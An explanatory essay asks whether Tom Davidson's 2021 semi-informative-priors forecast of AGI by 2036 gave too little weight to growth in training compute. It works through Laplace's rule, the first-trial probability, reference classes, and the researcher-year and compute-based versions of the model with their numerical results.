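# Did the 2021 outside-view forecasts of AGI give too little weight to growth in training compute?

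## What the 2021 forecasts said, and what "too little weight" could mean

Tom Davidson's forecast *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published in March 2021 by the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Its central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson based this on how long people had been trying to build AGI, how quickly the number of AI researchers was growing, and how quickly training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, was growing. For compute, he assumed that spending on the largest systems would rise to $1 billion by 2036.

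Training compute exceeded that assumption within a few years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. By 2025, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to its *Data on AI Models*. Whether the 8% forecast gave this growth too little weight depends on what the 8% was meant to express and on what "weight" means.

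Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, more than one order of magnitude higher.

The definition of AGI includes a condition on cost, so a system that matched human experts but cost a hundred times their wages would not qualify. A collection of narrow programs that together covered the whole range of cognitive work would qualify, as would a single general system.

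Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter companion to the full report, sorts evidence about AGI using two terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. An inside view starts from the specifics of the case, such as how much compute AGI would need and when someone could afford it, which problems remain unsolved, and how far today's systems fall short. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra wrote an inside-view forecast in 2020. An outside view starts from similar cases in the past and sets the specifics aside. Davidson wanted an outside view to use as a prior, which is the probability someone holds before considering a given body of evidence that may then change it.

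### Laplace's rule and the 20% answer

The simplest prior of this sort is about two centuries old. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an event whose probability we can judge only from its past record. He began by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then updated on the record. If the event has happened on all n occasions so far, the probability that it happens on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Taking recorded history to be five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, he used this rule to put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one.

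Every trial so far has failed to produce AGI, so here the rule gives the chance that the next trial succeeds after a run of failures. Call p the unknown chance of success in any one trial. After N failures, each possible value of p gets weight in proportion to (1 − p)^N, the probability of N failures in a row if p were the true value. The weighted average of p is the integral of p(1 − p)^N from zero to one, which is 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)), divided by the integral of (1 − p)^N over the same range, which is 1/(N + 1). The result is 1/(N + 2).

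Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a walk-through of the forecast with diagrams, explains the extra 2 without integrals. It treats the 2 as a pair of imaginary trials, one success and one failure, added to the real record before taking the fraction of successes. Without them, the fraction would be zero for anything not yet invented.

Davidson counted one trial per year. AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 yearly trials and no success. That makes the chance of AGI in 2021 equal to 1/66, or about 1.5%. If 2021 passes without AGI, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, then 1/68 for 2023, and so on, since every further failure is a little more evidence that the task is hard. The chance of getting through all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 without AGI is the product

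65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

where each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. (The full report prints the last factor as 81/82, which is one year too many. A footnote in the companion summary has it right, and the slip is worth about one percentage point.)

The crudest outside view gave 20%, two and a half times the figure Davidson ended up with. He had good reason not to stop there, because the same rule applied in 1956, with no failures yet on record, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten. Very ambitious research projects succeed far less often than that. The early figures also depend on the unit of time. The chance within the first decade rises to 99% if the rule counts months instead of years, and falls to 83% if it counts two-year blocks.

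Davidson illustrates the problem with an example. Someone sees a new building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for about another month. The guess is silly because it leaves out what we know about buildings in general, and Laplace's rule leaves out the same kind of knowledge. Davidson included it by replacing the rule's 50% chance of success on the first trial with a far lower one, which he based on how long comparable projects had taken.

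The calculation behind the 20% also leaves out compute. A year counts as one trial whether the largest training run grew tenfold or not at all. Faster growth in compute can raise the probability only if we change what counts as a trial, and Davidson did that too.

### The 8%, and the person in isolation

Using the lower starting probability and treating years as trials, Davidson estimated a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Accounting for growth in the research workforce and compute raised his central estimate to 8%. Other inputs he thought plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. He chose 2036 partly to compare his estimate with that of Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, who had written in 2016 that he saw a better than 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

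The central estimate rises to 20% by the end of the century, with 8 percentage points falling in the first sixteen years and 12 in the following sixty-four. Davidson's forecast did account for growth in inputs. He attributed the higher probabilities in the next few decades to fast growth in researchers and compute, which he expected to slow down later.

He used a thought experiment to explain what the 8% was supposed to represent. Suppose someone had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Once a year they receive a message containing only the latest figures on what has gone into the field, such as researcher-years and compute, and the news that nobody has built AGI yet. What probability of AGI by some later year would be reasonable for that person in 2021?

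This person has never heard of a chess program or a chatbot, and doesn't know whether the AI systems of 2020 are close to human ability or far behind it. Laplace limited his sunrise calculation in a similar way. His odds were for someone who knew only the record of past sunrises, and he added that they are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

The isolated person in Davidson's thought experiment hears how large the training runs are, so if Davidson mishandled compute, he mishandled evidence that his own rules allowed. The objection that he ignored how well GPT-3 wrote in 2020 is different, because he excluded that evidence deliberately and said so.

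He also recommended treating the outside view as a starting point and adjusting it up or down on inside-view evidence. In his worked example, someone convinced by the state of AI in 2020 that AGI could not arrive before the end of 2028 would roughly halve their probability of AGI by 2036. He warned that the framework does not attempt "all-things-considered probabilities". But the summary table in the same document labels the row containing the 8% "all-things-considered", meaning only that he had averaged over several versions of the framework. A reader who went straight to the table could easily have taken the 8% for his full opinion.

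### What "too little weight" could mean

Events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve, so the arrival of AGI before 2036 would not by itself show that Davidson's 8% estimate was unreasonable in 2021. To judge it, we have to look at how he reached it and how people used it. "Too little weight" can mean that he expected too little compute, that his probability responded too weakly to compute, or that people relied too much on his estimate. People often conflate these criticisms, but evidence for one may not support the others.

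Showing that Davidson expected too little compute requires comparing each of his assumptions, about spending and about the price of computation, with what happened. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives an example of why the inputs need separate checks, using Cotra's 2020 forecast and a later model that Davidson published in 2023. Both forecast far too little yearly growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Yet their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close. Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress, which cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, when the forecasters had expected a gain of about 30%. Blaming the error on training compute would therefore have been wrong. The 2021 prior is a different model with different assumptions, so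 its inputs need their own check.

A critic could accept all of Davidson's compute figures and still object that the probability moves too little when compute grows. In the version of his model based on compute, each fixed percentage increase in the largest training run counts as one more trial, so faster growth adds trials before 2036 and raises the probability. He then averaged this version with others. In his central estimate, the versions based on compute, years and researchers each got 30% of the initial weight, and the possibility that AGI can never be built got the other 10%. Davidson says he set these weights by intuition. A critic could therefore mean "too little weight" literally, and think the compute version should have got 60% or 90% instead of 30%.

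We can test this objection by putting the actual growth of compute into the model, changing nothing else, and seeing how much the 8% changes. The larger the change, the more the low compute forecast distorted the result. If the 8% hardly changes, the question becomes whether the model should respond more to compute. Records of training runs can't settle that, because a weak response might be a defect, or it might be reasonable for a forecaster who doesn't know within many orders of magnitude how much compute AGI requires.

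The complaint that people leaned too heavily on the number is about readers and institutions, and it could be true even if the model had no faults. Judging it requires knowing what people believed and what they funded. One piece of evidence is *AI Timelines*, a 2021 essay by Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He put the probability of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The central figures he reports from Davidson for those dates are 8%, 13% and 20%. His table lists the expert survey and Cotra's model as probability estimates, and puts Davidson's work in a separate part, under "angles on the burden of proof". He concluded from Davidson's work that AI has a short history and fast-growing investment, so nobody should be too surprised if transformative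 AI comes soon. At least one senior reader, then, used the 8% to answer people who thought the whole subject far-fetched, and gave much higher probabilities himself for 2060 and 2100.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that overly long timelines had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding, and he invited people who had been there to prove him wrong. He cited Cotra's forecast, with its median about thirty years away, as typical and did not mention Davidson's. He was also unimpressed by the defence that the foundation had conceded a 10% chance by 2036. He compared it to an expert in a good suit telling the passengers of a sinking ship, just as some of them start to look for the lifeboats, that there is a 10% chance of its going down within the week. One participant replied on the forum LessWrong that, as far as he could tell, most of the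 foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines than Cotra's median. The growth of training compute has no bearing on this disagreement, which grant records and testimony from the people who made the decisions could settle.

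## Rebuild the estimate from years of effort

Laplace's rule started from even odds on AGI in the first year of research, and its early figures depended on the unit of time. These two faults affect a forecast for 2036 by very different amounts. By the end of 2020, the record of failure was long enough that the choice of unit made little difference. The rule gives a 20.0% chance of AGI by 2036 if we count in months, with 768 failures so far and 192 months to come, and 19.8% if we count in years.

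The even odds at the start are the bigger problem. Davidson points out that lowering them to a believable level also lowers the estimate for 2036. A later essay, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, argues more generally that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives them a 50% chance of happening in the first time step.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, offered another repair, a formula that gives the same answer whether time is measured in months or years. For something that has never happened, and with one imaginary success added to the record, the probability is m/(m + n), where n is the time that has passed and m is the time ahead. For AGI, that is 16/(16 + 64), or exactly 20%, so this repair leaves the estimate unchanged. The formula also gives a project that has failed for one year a 50%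 chance of succeeding in the second, and one that has failed for thirty years a 50% chance of succeeding in the next thirty. Davidson accepts that pattern late in a project, when the failures outweigh people's initial beliefs, but he thinks it repeats Laplace's mistake near the beginning.

### The four inputs

His own rule has four settings and includes Laplace's rule as a special case. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of virtual successes determines how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. The start date determines which failures count, and the definition of a trial determines how many failures there have been. In the simplest version, a trial is one calendar year of sustained AI research, counted from 1956.

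The imaginary trials that Epoch AI used to explain Laplace's rule explain this one too. Laplace's imaginary record contains one success and one failure. Suppose instead that it contains v successes in vN trials, so that the fraction of successes is 1/N. After n real failures there are still v successes, now in vN + n trials. Dividing top and bottom by v gives the chance that the next trial succeeds:

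E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

Here p is the unknown chance of success in any one trial, and E(p) is its expected value given the record so far. The first-trial probability is 1/N, and v is the number of virtual successes. With N = 2 and v = 1, the formula becomes 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule.

Davidson's central choice was N = 300 and v = 1, which amounts to starting with one success in 300 imaginary years. Adding the 64 real failures up to the end of 2020 makes the chance of AGI in 2021 equal to 1/364, or about 0.27%. If 2021 fails as well, the chance for 2022 is 1/365, and so on down to 1/379 for 2036. The chance of sixteen more failures is

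363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958

which leaves 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI by the end of 2036. This is the 4% estimate from years of effort alone. Nothing in it depends on how many researchers there were or how much compute they used.

Under the same settings, the isolated person in 1956 should have given AGI a 25% chance of arriving within 100 years and a 50% chance within 299. They should have put about 18% on its arriving by the end of 2020, so its absence should not have surprised them much. Counting those 64 years without AGI lowers their estimate for 2036 by one percentage point, from the 5.2% they would have reached by keeping the chance at 1/300 every year.

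The rule also avoids the problem with units if we choose the first-trial probability to fit our definition of a trial. Suppose we think a project like this has a 10% chance of success in its first twenty years. That requires a first-trial probability of 1/181 with yearly trials, or 1/2,161 with monthly trials. Both give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

### Where 1/300 comes from

With one virtual success and a 1956 start, the calculation simplifies to 16/(N + 79), so the result depends almost entirely on N. Davidson estimated N using four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble the attempt to build AGI.

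He gave the most weight to the record of scientific fields that set out to reach an ambitious but feasible goal. He listed eleven advances, in areas such as physics, medicine and communication, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list contains only successes, which makes the record look better than it was, so his cautious estimate assumes a 25% chance of success within a hundred years. The 1/300 figure comes from that assumption. A more optimistic reading, with even odds of success within fifty years, gives about 1/50. He also thought it unreasonable to give a serious field less than a 3% chance of success in its first hundred years, which sets a floor of about 1/3,000.

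A second comparison checks for absurd results. Researchers in 2020 were trying to build many technologies besides AGI, and the same method applied to all of them shouldn't predict a large number of transformative technologies. Davidson assumed that ten such efforts were under way and that they would produce an expected total of fewer than 0.5 transformative technologies in a decade. That keeps the first-trial probability below 1/100. If we expect fewer than 0.25, the limit falls to 1/300.

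Past transformative technologies provide another upper limit on the chance of AGI in a given year, because AGI in particular is less likely to arrive that year than some transformative technology or other. Davidson assumed that two developments on that scale had occurred so far and that the chance of another in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress, which gave a limit of 1/130. The difficulty is that very few past developments, possibly none, had an impact comparable to AGI's.

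The best data came from mathematics. AI Impacts, a research group, had studied how long notable conjectures stay open, using a sample that wasn't chosen for difficulty. An open conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. But Davidson considered this the least informative of the four, because he doubted that settling a conjecture is much like building AGI.

The table puts each value into the formula, with his verdict on each class.

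| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 at that value | How informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of serious scientific fields | Floor 1/3,000; cautious 1/300; optimistic 1/50 | 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
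| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

Davidson called all of these arguments "fairly weak" and used no formula to combine them. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, preferred the upper part, and said that if he had to pick a number it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thought someone could reasonably differ from his figures by at least a factor of three in either direction. Reviewers proposed quite different comparisons, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of the academic reviewers, objected to giving the forecast's final probability to a decimal place when so many inputs were judgment calls.

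I would not rely on the agreement between the rows of the table, because the estimates from the class Davidson trusted most alone range from 0.5% to 12%.

Moving from 1/300 to 1/100, a disagreement of the size he calls reasonable, raises the estimate from 4.2% to 8.9%. That increase is at least as large as the rise from 4% to 8% that he later got by accounting for researchers and compute.

Hindsight may also have made 1/300 too low. The number is supposed to express what someone should have believed in 1956, but Davidson chose it knowing that the next 64 years had not produced AGI. He conceded in an online discussion that this may have made his range too conservative. If it did, the estimate counts the years without AGI twice, once in the choice of N and again in n. He also agreed that researchers' optimism before the Dartmouth meeting was some reason to start higher, though nowhere near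 50%.

### What moves the answer and what doesn't

The estimate responds to the first-trial probability unevenly. At 1/1,000 it is 1.5%, and doubling so small a starting probability nearly doubles the result. At 1/100 it is 8.9%, but doubling again to 1/50 brings it only to 12%, because a person who started out more hopeful has more to learn from 64 failures. Even Laplace's 1/2 gets no further than 20%. (The walk-through by Epoch AI gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which is a slip. The 4% is the result for 2036, and a first-trial probability of 4% would have produced about 15%.)

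The failures so far contribute very little to the lowest estimates. For this formula to give an estimate below 1%, N has to exceed about 1,500, which means believing in 1956, before the work began, that AGI would need more than 1,500 years of effort to reach even odds. Decades of failed attempts are therefore a poor argument for a very low probability, and Davidson counts this among his main lessons.

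For the same reason, the number of virtual successes makes little difference at N = 300. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 makes the 64 failures count as 128, which lowers the chance for 2021 from 1/364 to 1/428 and the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. Using 10 virtual successes raises the 2036 estimate to 5.1%. With Laplace's N = 2, the failures far outnumber N, so the same halving cuts the estimate from 20% to 11%.

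Davidson preferred to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes because lower values make the estimate fall too much after failures and higher values make it fall too little. Suppose someone starts with a yearly chance of 1/100. With 0.1 virtual successes, fifty failures would lower their estimate to 1/600, although fifty failures are not very surprising at those odds. With 10 virtual successes, a hundred failures would lower it only to 1/110. But a run of a hundred failures has only a 37% chance if the true figure is 1/100, so it should lower the estimate further.

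An earlier start date adds failed years, and a later one removes them. With one virtual success, each extra failed year has the same effect as raising N by one. Counting from 1945, the date Davidson gives for the first digital computer, lowers the estimate only to 4.1%. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises it to 4.8%. The earliest start he considered was 5000 BC, based on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. Taken literally, this adds almost seven thousand failures and lowers the estimate to 0.2%.

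But a year in 5000 BC saw far less technological progress than a year after 1956, so it shouldn't count as a full trial. Davidson tried weighting each year by world population, by economic growth, and by growth in French income per person, his stand-in for progress at the technological frontier. The period before 1956 then counts as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the estimate is about 3%. After varying both settings, he widened his range for the calendar-year version slightly, to between 1% and 10%, and kept 4% as the centre.

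### Is AI research a series of trials?

All of this assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The person's estimate of that chance falls with each year that fails to produce it, so the formula makes the first year of research the most likely one for AGI to arrive. That implies AGI was more likely in 1957 than in 1970, which nobody believes. Davidson discusses this point at length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser's review and grants that the assumption is unrealistic.

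One of the harsher readers of Epoch AI's walk-through called any conclusion drawn from such a model worthless. The reader argued that the earliest attempts at any invention have essentially no chance of success, and later ones not much more, until people understand the prerequisites well enough that success becomes almost inevitable. On this view, there is no clear "first trial", and no reason to expect its probability of success to be informative about later trials.

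Another reader answered with Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of materials, any of which might have worked, and he could have hit on carbonised cotton sooner or later than he did, so his search does look like a series of lottery tickets. The critic replied that this search was a short stretch near the end of a much longer effort. Inventors had been making incandescent lamps since early in the nineteenth century, and the ancient Greeks could not have made one, however many of them had tried. So a constant chance of success might describe the search for a filament, but not the whole history of electric light.

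The critic is right about how inventions happen, but the forecast doesn't depend on treating research as a series of trials. We can instead use the formula to describe uncertainty about how many years of work AGI requires. With N = 300 and v = 1, the probability that it takes more than n years is 299/(299 + n). Someone may be certain that success is impossible before some hidden threshold and guaranteed after it. If the formula describes their uncertainty about where the threshold lies, and they know only that 64 years were not enough, they will also give AGI a 4.2% chance of arriving in the next 16 years. Davidson likewise defends the framework by the spread of probabilities it produces, whether or not research really consists of trials.

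The probability distribution still has an implausible peak at the start. Davidson tested this with what he calls the conjunctive model, which supposes that AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. To keep the comparison fair, he held the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at about 25%.

With two achievements, each needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100. The chance that a given one is complete by the end of 2020 is then 64/163, or 39%. The chance that both are complete is 15% by the end of 2020 and 20% by the end of 2036. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance that it arrives in the next sixteen years is (0.20 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or 5.4% using unrounded figures. With a hundred achievements, this chance is 6.9%. The estimate rises because the model shifts probability from the first few decades, when nobody could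 have finished everything, to later years.

He also simulated a sequential model, in which each step can start only after the previous one is finished. The yearly chance stays low for longer in this model, but after about fifty years it is within a factor of two of the simple formula's.

Part of this agreement might come from holding the hundred-year chance fixed. If we fix the median at 299 years instead, two achievements give 4.3% and ten give 4.0%, both very close to the original 4.2%. More extreme assumptions can give a very different estimate. Davidson describes a version with a hundred achievements that fixes the chance of AGI within five hundred years at about a third, the value implied by a first-trial probability of 1/1,000. This leaves almost no chance of AGI in the first hundred years of effort, and so a very low chance by 2036. He thought it unreasonable to be confident in this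 version, though he gave it some weight.

The agreement depends much more on the isolated person not knowing how many achievements are missing. In the two-achievement model, they know that at least one is missing in 2020 but not whether both are, and they should give 56% to one missing and 44% to two. Learning that only one was missing would raise their estimate for 2036 from 5.4% to 8.9%. Learning that both were would lower it to 0.8%, since two separate things with an 8.9% chance each would have to happen within sixteen years. Those two estimates differ by a factor of eleven, while changing the number of achievements in the model, without telling the person how many are missing, changes the estimate by less than a factor of two.

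Davidson reports the same effect in an appendix, using Laplace's 50% starting probability. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one achievement is missing, 4% if two are missing and 0.8% if three are. He left these figures out of his main estimate because they require a judgment about how far AI had come, which the isolated person cannot make.

The steep fall also depends on the assumption that the achievements are independent. In Davidson's example, researchers have completed 997 out of a thousand, but the model still treats the last three as hard, because each has resisted decades of work and the other successes don't change its estimate for them. In practice, a field that had just solved 997 problems would have good reason to expect the next three to be solved sooner. The objection therefore does little to weaken the 4% as an estimate for someone who knows only that AGI has not arrived,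 but that estimate is a poor guide for anyone who can see which parts of the problem remain and how quickly the others were solved.

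## Trace how researcher growth and compute raised the estimate

Counting years gives 1956, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2019, when about 22,400 researchers published in the field. It also ignores how much training runs have grown, even though the isolated person in Davidson's thought experiment hears about the growth in both researchers and training runs.

Davidson therefore ran the formula again with two other kinds of trial. Counting research as trials raised his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting compute raised it to 15%. In its walk-through, Epoch AI ranks these adjustments and the choice of reference classes as the most important part of the framework.

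### Researcher-years

In the researcher version, a trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years, meaning all the work that people have put into AI so far. The definition comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, while a negative φ means that the easy discoveries have gone and the remaining ones take more work.

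The argument depends only on φ being below 1. If φ were equal to 1, the percentage rate of improvement would be δ × L, so it would have risen as the number of researchers grew. Through the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially, but technology improved by a roughly steady percentage each year.

Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time makes A proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is total researcher-years. A 1% rise in R then produces the same percentage rise in A however large R already is. If φ is 0.5, A rises by about 2%. Davidson also assumes, as Jones's model does not, that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The chance of AGI from each 1% rise in R is therefore also unknown but constant.

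When the workforce grows by a steady percentage, each year contains the same number of trials, as in the calendar version. Faster growth means more trials per year.

This version also needs a first-trial probability. Davidson carried over the 1/300 he had chosen for calendar years rather than looking for data on how much research other ambitious projects took. He reasoned that 1/300 described a typical field and that a typical field grows. He took typical growth to be 4.3% a year, the average increase in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. He then set the chance per trial so that a field growing at that rate would have exactly the same probability as before, 4.2% by 2036. The estimate therefore changes only if AI research grew faster or slower than 4.3% a year.

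He found no source that tracked the number of AI researchers from year to year, so he relied on proxies, which gave widely different growth rates. Attendance at the largest AI conferences had risen by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, while one count of publications showed growth of only 3% a year over the latest decade. He preferred the data in the *AI Index 2019*, an annual survey of the field, which showed peer-reviewed papers growing by 11.4% a year over two decades, and he assumed 11% annual growth in researchers.

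At 11% growth, a year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years to the end of 2020 therefore count as 159 typical years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 as 40 typical years of further attempts. The calendar calculation was 16/(299 + 64 + 16). The new one is

40/(299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8.0%

Multiplying the trials by 2.5 multiplies the probability by less than 2.5, because it also multiplies the failures. Growth of 21% a year would give a probability of only 11%, and growth of 3% a year would give 3.2%.

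The estimate depends as much on the growth rate for a typical field as on the rate for AI. The US average reflects large, established fields, and small young ones may well grow faster. Davidson therefore also tried 8.6%, the high end of the growth rates for individual fields. AI's 11% then looks only a little unusual, and the estimate falls to 5.1%, which removes about three quarters of the gain from counting researchers. He kept 4.3% as his main choice but granted that one could argue for higher values.

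A surge in hiring also takes time to affect the estimate, because the trials depend on the accumulated total of researcher-years. Suppose the workforce grew by 11% a year until 2020 and by 16% a year afterwards. By 2036 the accumulated total would be about 8 times its 2020 level, compared with almost 11 times if the total itself had grown by 16% a year. Compute has no such lag in this framework, since a record training run counts in full as soon as it is complete.

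Another drawback of the researcher version, which Davidson acknowledges, is that his formula treats fast growth in the workforce only as a source of more attempts. People join a field partly because it is making progress, so that growth is also evidence of progress.

### Compute

For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount used to train any AI system so far. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast. The equation is the same as before, with the largest training run in place of accumulated research. A year in which nobody beats the record contains no trials. The definition therefore builds in the hypothesis that bigger individual training runs drive progress towards AGI.

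Counting percentage increases in compute as trials works better than counting every 10^20 FLOP, because absolute amounts with one virtual success concentrate the formula's probability in a narrow range. Whatever amount we choose as the median requirement for AGI, there is only a 9% chance that AGI needs less than a tenth of it and a 9% chance that it needs more than ten times as much. The remaining 82% falls within a hundredfold range, which is too narrow for someone who can't say whether AGI needs 10^24 FLOP or 10^41.

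Absolute amounts also give strange results. An input that grows exponentially passes through a hundredfold range quickly, so most of the probability falls within about twenty years. If each researcher-year counted as a trial, a thousand years of failure with an exponentially growing workforce would not lower the chance of success in the next year.

If each 1% increase in compute counts as a trial, every tenfold increase contains about 231 trials. Going from 10^6 to 10^7 FLOP therefore adds as many trials as going from 10^23 to 10^24, even though the first step cost almost nothing and the second cost millions of dollars. Orders of magnitude are therefore a convenient unit for the rest of the calculation.

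The count begins with the amount of computation that $1 bought in 1956. Davidson assumed that the price of computation fell by 11 orders of magnitude between then and 2020. The largest training run he knew of was for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose training used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $4.6 million. The increase in spending from $1 to $4.6 million adds 6.7 orders of magnitude, so the count up to 2020 was 17.7 orders of magnitude without AGI. The choice of $1 is arbitrary, but starting from $10 or $100 would have added only about one or two percentage points to the result.

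He assumed that computation would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, following Cotra's tentative projections. He then considered a conservative case, in which the largest training run would cost $100 million, and an aggressive case, in which it would cost $100 billion. The aggressive figure came from the high end of Cotra's forecast, and he thought it plausible only if earlier investments produced promising and profitable systems. (The heading above the aggressive results on the web page misprints this figure as $100 million.) In the final calculation he used $1 billion.

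| Spending on the largest run by 2036 | Growth from GPT-3, in orders of magnitude | Size of the run |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3.3 | about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $1 billion | 4.3 | about 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| $100 billion | 6.3 | about 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP |

The middle case assumes growth of 4.3 orders of magnitude in 16 years, or a factor of 1.9 a year, which is almost exactly the average rate since 1956. Davidson's own figures show that spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. His final calculation therefore assumed that the recent acceleration would mostly fade and that the largest run would grow at its long-term average pace.

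### Four ways to set the starting probability

The hard part was choosing the chance of success per trial. There is no list of past inventions with the compute each one took, so Davidson used four methods and described each as speculative.

In one method, he asked how many doublings of the compute used in the largest training run are equivalent to one doubling of total researcher-years, and called the answer X. For evidence he used an OpenAI study of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. A workforce growing at 11% a year would have roughly doubled total researcher-years in that time. One doubling of research therefore had the same effect as about 5.5 doublings of compute, and he set X at 5.

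A high X makes each doubling of compute less valuable. Davidson argues that compute could still have driven the field's recent progress, as many people believed, because it had been growing so fast. He also thought 5.5 might be too low, since research contributes in other ways, such as new designs for neural networks. He conceded that, strictly speaking, his isolated person shouldn't see a study of particular AI systems.

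As in the researcher version, a doubling of total research takes about 16.5 typical years at 4.3% growth. With X at 5, each tenfold increase in compute equals about 11 of those years. The period up to 2020 then counts as 193 years of failed attempts, and the $100 million case adds 37 years of further attempts. The estimate is 37/(299 + 193 + 37), or 7%. The $100 billion case gives 13%.

The result depends heavily on X. If a doubling of compute counts as much as a doubling of research, so that X is 1, the two spending cases give 13% and 22%. At X = 10 they give 4.4% and 8.1%, and the conservative case is barely above the calendar version. With X = 1 and $100 billion of spending, a first-trial probability of 1/3,000 would still give 8%.

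The other methods use biological anchors, which are estimates of the compute AGI might need, based on the brain, a human lifetime or evolution. Cotra built a separate forecast on such estimates. Joseph Carlsmith, another colleague, had estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Over the first 30 years of life, or about 10^9 seconds, that adds up to about 10^24 FLOP. The lifetime anchor assigns a 50% chance to AGI arriving by the time a training run uses that much compute, still counting from 1956.

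GPT-3's training compute was already within about a factor of three of 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who had used the lifetime anchor from the beginning should have given AGI almost even odds of arriving by 2020, and would have lowered their estimate a good deal when it didn't arrive. The estimate after that reduction is 9% in the conservative case and 16% in the aggressive one.

For the evolution anchor, Davidson used Cotra's estimate that the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors performed about 10^41 FLOP, and gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by that point. He also set a minimum of about 10^21 FLOP, equal to two weeks of brain computation, because developers would probably need to run an AGI for at least that long to test and correct it. If AGI was impossible below that level, earlier failures carry no information, and the count should start there. GPT-3's training compute was only 2.5 orders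 of magnitude above the minimum, and the median is 20 above it, so the conservative case gives 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%, and the aggressive case gives 22%.

The evolution anchor produces higher probabilities than the lifetime anchor, even though its median requirement is 17 orders of magnitude higher, because it starts counting late. With the same median and $1 billion of spending, the estimate is about 8% if we count from 1956 and 16% if we start at 10^21 FLOP.

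Davidson also considered combining the late start with the lifetime anchor, which gives between 30% and 50% by 2036. He rejected the combination because it puts even odds on AGI arriving within a gap of three orders of magnitude, which he thought far too confident for such speculative hypotheses. The two ideas also conflict, since people who take the lifetime anchor seriously usually allow that AGI might run on much less compute than a brain, and the late start's minimum rules that out. Still, his framework could have given far higher probabilities in 2021 if he had judged that the anchors deserved more confidence.

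The last method replaces the usual formula with a log-uniform distribution. It assigns an initial probability of 4% to each order of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, and leaves 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more compute than evolution used. Removing the range GPT-3 had already covered raises the 4% to about 4.5% for each remaining order of magnitude. The conservative case covers 3.3 of these, for a total of 15%, and the aggressive case gives 29%.

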